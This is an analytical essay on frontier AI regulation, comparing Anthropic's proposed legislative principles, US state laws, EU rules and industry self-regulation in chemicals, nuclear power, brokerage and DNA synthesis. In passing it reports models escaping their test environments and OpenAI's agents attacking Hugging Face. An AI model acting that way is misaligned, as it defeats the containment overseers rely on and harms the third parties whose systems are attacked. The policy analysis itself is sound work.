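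In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes these terms from Politico and calls the bill a bad joke.

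Amodei's second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", appeared on 30 November and went further, setting out five principles for legislation. The table compares them with what Anthropic was already doing. The details come from Zvi; Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which attacks the plan but lists its parts carefully; and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

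| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic did without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Had begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed body, with power to block releases, training and internal use | Tested its models and allowed some outside testing |
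| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for evaluators from the government or licensed organisations | Had let evaluators in, though Zvi says developers still withhold some of the promised access |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve future models | Planned a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without adequate safeguards | Postponed its next model's training by at least six weeks |

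Under the last principle, the agency could block a model that posed no imminent danger, which the October bill would not have allowed. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. The limit would probably exempt work on safety and security.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals have to observe it too, which fits the argument about competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, sees such proposals as an attempt to burden smaller competitors.

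Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. He thinks neither regulation nor liability is enough alone, and Zvi agrees. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA prefers one national standard. At the December panel that Keith covered, Schruers warned that inconsistent state rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

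Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Some legislators want to go further than he does. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### The claim about universal compliance

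Amodei wants a law mainly because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished. He welcomed the White House accord but does not think voluntary rules are enough. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

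Amodei's claim is strongest for dangers that other developers can't contain afterwards. If a single developer releases a model that helps novices make biological weapons, the care taken by all the others does little to protect the public. Rogue AI agents may be different. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that if several responsible developers controlled most of the resources, their AI systems could detect and counter rogue ones. On that view, voluntary rules that most developers adopt are worth having even if one refuses.

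Other developers made different requests on the same day. According to the Axios report, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Shared limits and a global pact could be agreements between companies or countries, so Amodei's essay is by far the clearest request for a statute.

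The request may not succeed soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed and that Congress was unlikely to have the votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might work with Democrats on safety.

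### Enforcing the rules

A penalty deters a developer only if the developer thinks it might be caught. In the first game, the penalty had to exceed 1. If inspectors catch one offender in five, it must exceed 5, because the average penalty for going fast is then a fifth of the full amount. To deter a developer like Karnofsky's eager racers, it must exceed 10.

Inspectors also need a standard to enforce. Just Security points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to reduce cybersecurity risks but does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction, so the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. In the example of the safeguard that costs 10, the developer could choose a cheaper one that removed only a small part of the danger and claim to have complied.

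Amodei's principles have a similar weakness. Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't know how to word the requirement so that an unwilling company can't satisfy it with a worthless report. He has the same doubt about tests and audits. The power to block a model would help, but only if officials could recognise a bad report and were prepared to act on it.

### Developers in other countries

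If Alder is American and Birch is Chinese, a US law might penalise only Alder. Alder would then be careful while Birch went fast, and Alder would get 1 instead of the 2 it would have got in an open race. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Hot Air makes the same objection to Amodei's plan and notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. But a single index is weak evidence that the gap has closed, and Amodei puts the US lead at rarely more than six to twelve months.

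He wants to protect that lead while American developers slow down. His proposals include blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access to data centres from China, and preventing the theft of model weights. These measures would make it harder for Birch to go fast, and would not require its consent. They would give US developers only limited time, since Chinese companies are working on their own chips and methods.

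The Chinese government warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement in its AI safety framework, according to Hot Air. But a foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", so there is little sign yet of an agreement on pace.

Foreign competition is a weaker objection to laws that protect outsiders. A safeguard that saves society five times what it costs an American developer is worth requiring whether or not Chinese developers adopt it, unless the cost drives customers to a more dangerous foreign model. A few days of tests would probably not have that effect, but a long mandatory wait before developers can use each model to help build the next might.

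### Rules that age

Laws that define a frontier model by the computing power used in training soon go out of date, as critics of SB 1047 warned. California's current law and New York's use that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training one of today's frontier models takes about 10^27, according to Hot Air, so these laws can now cover models trained with a tenth of that computing power. A fixed list of tests would have the opposite problem of missing abilities that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

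Amodei's answer is to leave the details to an agency. Congress would create the waiting period and the power to block models, while the agency would set the capability thresholds and could lengthen the wait as models improved. He names the Commerce Department's small testing centre, which would need much more money and more stable leadership before it could decide whether the developer of each new frontier model may go ahead.

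## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

In the first game, Alder and Birch would each gain by breaking a promise to be careful. Companies in several older industries have made similar promises, and researchers have measured how some of those companies behaved afterwards.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

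Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to follow more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. They had to keep reducing waste, for example, but the practices did not specify by how much. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the programme, described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

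Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care. To test whether the program reduced pollution, King and Lenox followed 3,606 US facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register of the toxic emissions that factories report. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members of the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

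King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how much a company may spill before it must report an emergency. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit for its size and industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

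When the programme began, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. But they found no sign that membership had helped, with or without this adjustment.

The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1989, mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners and regulators to focus on companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start.

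Later research on the same programme gave a more mixed picture. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants up to 2001, accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and again concluded that membership had made pollution worse. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that joining reduced members' accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion stops production and injures the company's own workers, so managers have more to gain from preventing it than from reducing emissions that few people notice.

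The association made independent certification mandatory from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his study with Lenox helped bring this about and that later research seems to show benefits. But the article he cites for those benefits appeared in 2005, too early to measure what certification achieved.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' accident records after certification with the change at other companies over the same years, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The certifiers mainly checked that companies had a management system, which even a badly run plant can have. The auditors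 in the White House accord could run into the same problem.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. They agreed to let the institute's inspectors, some on loan from other plants, examine their operations, and to correct the problems the inspectors found.

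Joseph Rees considers the institute a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his detailed account of its early years. Unplanned emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from around seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and there were no non-members to compare with, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the institute.

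Rees gives several reasons for its success. The first is that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes all reactor operators contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

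The companies also put pressure on one another. The institute gives each plant a numerical grade, and chief executives learn at its conferences how their plants compare. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists the grades, the involvement of chief executives, the effect on insurance rates and confidentiality among the reasons the institute works. Staff may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but the public then can't check the institute's judgment.

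The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backed up the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that government regulation reduced competition between the companies. Most had local monopolies on selling electricity, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to rivals that spent less.

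Critics doubt that the regulator was always ready to act. The Project On Government Oversight (1999), a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors from both the NRC and the institute had missed the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) credits the NRC with restoring a good safety culture at several plants, which suggests that the institute's inspections and peer pressure had not been enough there. The group adds that conditions inside the NRC may be as bad as they once were at those plants.

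The two bodies also work closely together. They jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), in which the United States reports to other countries on its nuclear safety. An industry body that does its job well may make the regulator less watchful, even though the body's authority depends on the regulator.

### FINRA and the planned AI standards body

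The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. It has more than 3,000 member firms, far too many for each to watch the others, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

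FINRA has legal powers and publishes brokers' disciplinary records, but it has been far from completely effective. The public records make its results unusually easy to study. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA also missed large frauds. In 2009, a committee of its board reported that staff had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth billions of dollars, years before the authorities stopped him.

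In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a similar organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that month, said the companies and the administration might soon agree on one. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

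The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to the fullest summary of the report, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order to create a joint public and private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected to new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took any further part.

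The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they had not set out any enforcement powers.

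The planned body would therefore have tasks similar to FINRA's but less authority. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading with the public, whereas a developer that left the AI body could keep selling its models. In that respect the plan is closer to the original Responsible Care, although using outside auditors would improve on self-assessment.

### DNA-synthesis companies

Leung cites DNA-synthesis companies as an example of an industry that acted before governments did. These companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promised to compare every gene ordered with a database of dangerous organisms and to check who the customers were. The US government issued guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

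This is good evidence for Leung's claim that companies can move first, but the screening has never covered the whole market. The consortium has said that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can try a company outside the consortium, and that company saves the cost of employing experts to investigate suspicious orders. The consortium can exclude a member that stops screening but cannot prevent it from selling DNA.

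Screening by companies can also fail. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. A knowledgeable buyer could therefore get past most of the companies, though the 36 may have had screening that the researchers managed to evade. Nobody had learned this from the companies' ordinary business, because a dangerous order that passes unnoticed looks like any other sale.

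### The conditions for success

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company does and have no stake in protecting it. The table compares the four industries on this condition and others that seem to have affected the results.

| Condition | Chemical companies | Nuclear plants | Brokers | DNA-synthesis companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
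| Few companies | No, and most stayed outside | A few dozen, all members | No, but the law makes them join | A few large ones, with others outside |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong, with shared liability | Moderate | Weak, because few people know of them |
| Breaches that others can see | Emissions, through a federal register | Yes for inspectors, rarely for the public | Partly, through complaints and public records | Rarely |
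| Power to exclude | Existed but unused by 2000 | Strong, because plants need insurance | Strong | Weak |
| A state threat | General pollution law | A regulator that can close plants | A regulator that oversees FINRA | Weak, mainly guidance |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Self-regulation can work in an industry with thousands of firms if the law makes them join the self-regulatory body, as it does with brokers. Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, but that was not enough without some way to punish members.

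### Whether frontier AI meets these conditions

Frontier AI has few leading companies, so each can watch its rivals and their chief executives can negotiate directly. But they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did, and some of the companies that matter may stay outside the new body. According to 李, its founders did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of freely downloadable models at first. A developer outside the body could then serve customers whom members refuse, as a DNA company outside the consortium can. CNA reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A body that included everyone would therefore also need rules that smaller companies could afford to follow.

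AI developers partly share a reputation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments, so people could easily conclude that the whole industry was careless. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public and government distrust. Distrust may explain why AI developers want a standards body, but each could still leave the effort to the others. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*.

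Developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI. Its rivals could gain customers from such an incident by presenting themselves as safer. Developers would have a much stronger reason to inspect one another if each had to help pay compensation for the others' accidents, but only a legislature could impose that requirement on all of them.

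Breaches are hard to detect. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because a law made factories report their emissions, and they doubted that such comparisons were possible in many other industries. No public register records how often each AI developer's agents escape or how many safety tests the developer skips. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit are the closest equivalent to the nuclear institute's inspectors, provided that they can examine more than the developers choose to show them.

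Vague promises make breaches even harder to prove. On 4 December executives from several AI companies helped launch the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". To check compliance, an auditor would first have to decide what share was proportionate. The researcher's testing rule would be easier to audit if it named the tests and set a deadline for developers to finish them.

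A self-regulatory body for frontier AI would have the most difficulty making exclusion a real penalty. Developers would have to need membership for something, as nuclear operators need membership of their institute for insurance. Insurers, large customers or companies that rent out computing power could require membership, but competitors that arranged such a requirement between themselves might break antitrust law. King and Lenox identified antitrust law as an obstacle for the chemical association too. Fladgate reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because Congress gave it its role and a public agency approves its rules.

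AI developers face a real but unpredictable threat of government action. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June showed that officials can force a leading model off the market within hours, which is as severe as closing a nuclear plant. But a plant's managers can avoid a shutdown by meeting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published requirements. AI developers have no published rule specifying which test results would bring another such letter, so the threat gives them little reason to run any particular test.

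In September Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. For US developers, a more immediate threat would be a law that allowed the Commerce Department to block models, as three bills in Congress propose. Under such a law, the new standards body could report a member that failed its tests to the department, which could stop the release, much as the nuclear institute reported plants to the NRC.

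## How company rules turn into law, or keep law away

Many of the researchers who began working on developers' own rules in 2023 didn't expect those rules to be enough. They hoped that a few companies would try them first and that legislators would later require them of every developer. On this view, persuading one developer to adopt the testing rule also makes it easier to impose the rule on the others by law. But a legislator might see that developer following the rule voluntarily and conclude that no law is needed.

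### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made this case in October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its first policy. He had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies and was urging developers to adopt them. His argument that they would help regulation has four steps:

1. To follow its own policy, a developer has to work out how to measure dangerous abilities and what to do about a bad result. It improves these procedures with use, and a regulator can later adopt them instead of inventing its own.
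2. A published policy shows legislators what companies already do, which helps them design a requirement and defend it as practical.
3. The policy gives critics a specific text to argue about. They can press the company to improve it, or use its gaps to show why a law should demand more.
4. When a leading developer says it might have to stop until its safeguards improve, other people can more easily argue that AI needs serious precautions.

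Christiano did not want voluntary policies to replace regulation. He expected some developers to refuse them and doubted that anyone would oversee the rest adequately. He roughly estimated that a very good policy might reduce the risk tenfold, but thought people could still reasonably object to private companies causing a 1 percent risk of human extinction. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further but would be hard to achieve.

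His support also depended on a prediction about politics. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" about company policies if he had thought they made regulation harder. He did not consider himself an expert on this, and relied partly on his impression that people with more policy experience agreed with him. He had mostly promoted the policies where he thought the likely alternative was less action. Someone who believed a strict law was achievable in 2023 would have compared the policies with that law instead.

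Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted governments to write companies' policies into law early. He argued that this would make it "easier not harder" to pass better rules later, because legislators would get repeated opportunities as AI became more important to the economy. Anyone who expected AI to advance too fast for a second attempt had more reason to hold out for a strict law the first time.

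### From company policies to the EU code

Companies' published frameworks for severe risks are a good test of these predictions, because they began as a voluntary practice and legislators on two continents have since written them into their rules. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later that May, sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define how much risk would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, they would not develop or release it. Nobody could penalise a company that broke these promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks left open when the company would pause.

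The European Union then added legal force through the AI Act, which requires companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that signs its safety chapter must write a framework, keep it up to date and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

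The code also comes close to requiring companies to pause. A signer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The company chooses the limit, but the AI Office can question it. Under the act itself, the Commission can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing.

### The three American state laws

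California's legislators first tried to require more than disclosure. SB 1047, the 2024 bill whose computing threshold critics disliked, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three academics to lead a report on what California should do instead.

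*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information about their safety practices, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents would help others check it. The report did not endorse any bill, but the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, cites the group's work and largely follows this plan.

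The California statute reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use.

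Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three. The table compares them with the European rules. The California and New York entries follow the statutes. The Illinois entries combine Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

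| Law | What the developer must do | Who checks | Largest fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; signers also write a framework and report on each model | The Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at each release; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
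| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with the 72-hour deadline, and hire an independent auditor every year | The auditor and the state emergency agency, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

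The American fines are small for companies of this size. A California fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that the framework duty covers. A developer could easily gain more than that by skipping a test if this brought a new model to market sooner. The laws probably depend more on publicity and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than on the fines.

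But the public will see only part of the record. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. California and New York also exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office will publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

The statutes support Christiano's second and third steps. California's legislators found that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. They concluded that the law should require them to. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same wording. In both states, the companies' practice showed that the requirement was feasible, and gaps in that practice gave legislators a reason to impose it.

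### What New York took out

The New York legislature originally passed a much stronger law in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court to order a developer to comply.

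Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the first version entirely. It dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and the duties on safeguards and repeatable tests, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. The new revenue threshold for large developers is identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

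Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

The amendment created an office with some power. It can write regulations and consider asking for more information, and developers must pay its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file it correctly and still release a very dangerous model.

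The first version of the act would have required a developer that ran the researcher's test and found a severe danger to withhold the model until it had dealt with the danger. The amended act requires the developer only to follow its own framework.

### Enforced self-regulation and the easy rule

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained the theory behind such laws in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they call enforced self-regulation, each company writes rules suited to its business and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff then do most of the enforcement, and if managers overrule them, the head of compliance must tell the regulator. A company that breaks its approved rules can be punished as if it had broken a law the state wrote.

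This arrangement keeps the expertise and speed that Leung and Frazier saw in companies' own rules. Managers may also take a rule more seriously if they helped write it.

The weakness is that a company may write itself an easy rule. A developer could adopt the testing rule but choose a test its models are unlikely to fail, or set the threshold for action so high that no model will reach it soon. Ayres and Braithwaite knew companies would be tempted to do this, so they wanted the regulator to approve the rules and public interest groups to have a say.

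In the United States, neither California nor New York requires an official to judge whether a developer's framework would make a model safe before the developer relies on it. California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but it doesn't name a test, set a threshold or require any minimum safeguard. New York's wording is a little stricter, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

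The Illinois law requires yearly audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the other two laws. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, so if that framework contains an easy test, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer ran it.

These laws may even discourage ambitious promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking a promise to run a difficult test but not for declining to make one. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic, for whatever reason, already meets its legal duties through a compliance framework separate from its RSP. SB 53 also lets a developer that weakens its legal framework wait up to 30 days after the change to publish the new version and a justification.

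The state laws still help the researcher somewhat. Once a developer includes the test in its framework, its managers can't quietly ignore it without risking a lawsuit. Developers must also describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If most of the leading companies adopted the test, the others would have to explain publicly how they approach it, even if they decided against using it.

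Company rules and law also influence each other. Williams and Freund observe that the information in Anthropic's new Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what California and the EU code already require developers to report to officials. By publishing these reports, Anthropic gives the public information similar to what it must give governments.

### Private regulators under government oversight

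A government could avoid rules that are easy on developers by having someone else write the details. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, a government decides what results it wants and licenses private companies as regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the results.

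Suppose the government wanted to limit how many times a year AI agents break into other companies' systems. One private regulator might require more testing before release, while another might rely on constant monitoring. The government could count the break-ins, so it would not need to know which method was better.

This works less well for catastrophes. If a single disaster is too many, a government can't compare private regulators by the number of disasters they allow, so its officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. Developers would also choose and pay their regulators, which would give the regulators a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid credit-rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to mortgage investments that then collapsed.

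Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the United States should for now rely on private governance at least as much as on law, because nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe. Governments can imprison people and seize their property, so their rules should be stable and predictable, which makes governments bad at experimenting. Private bodies lack those powers and can change their rules as they learn. Once some rules have proved effective, a government could write them into law, or leave the private bodies in charge and supervise them.

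Ball distinguishes this from letting the industry govern itself. He wants the private bodies to include people from outside the industry, and he thinks several such bodies could compete. He admits that his plan requires the public to trust the AI field with a great deal of power, but he considers the risk worth taking if there are clear transparency rules and government oversight. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that Ball treated all regulation as a distraction from more urgent work, when some of it is meant to prevent deaths that would make everything else irrelevant.

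Two California bills introduced in 2025 apply these ideas. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations certify AI models as safe under the attorney general's supervision. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a reason to seek it because it gave them some protection in court if a certified model later injured someone. A lenient certifier could then have protected a careless developer from lawsuits by the people it harmed.

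As introduced, AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. This is useful under a law like Illinois's, where the value of the yearly audit depends on who carries it out.

### Liability

A company's rule can affect its rivals even if no legislature copies it. People harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence, and the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care. Other companies' practices are evidence of what was reasonable. If three leading developers test every new model for hacking ability before their staff use it, a fourth that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself.

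American courts can require more precautions than an industry usually takes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have persuaded them to shelter. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court still held the owner liable because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By similar reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for leaving out the safeguard in the earlier example, which cost 10 and prevented an average of 50 in harm.

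This appeals even to some people who think public policy matters far more than company policy. They expect developers' lawyers to anticipate such lawsuits and insist on whatever courts might regard as good practice. One or two careful companies could then raise the standard for the others before anyone sues.

A company's promises can also make it liable. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter points out that shareholders may be able to sue a listed company that misled them about its safety practices. This now applies to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November.

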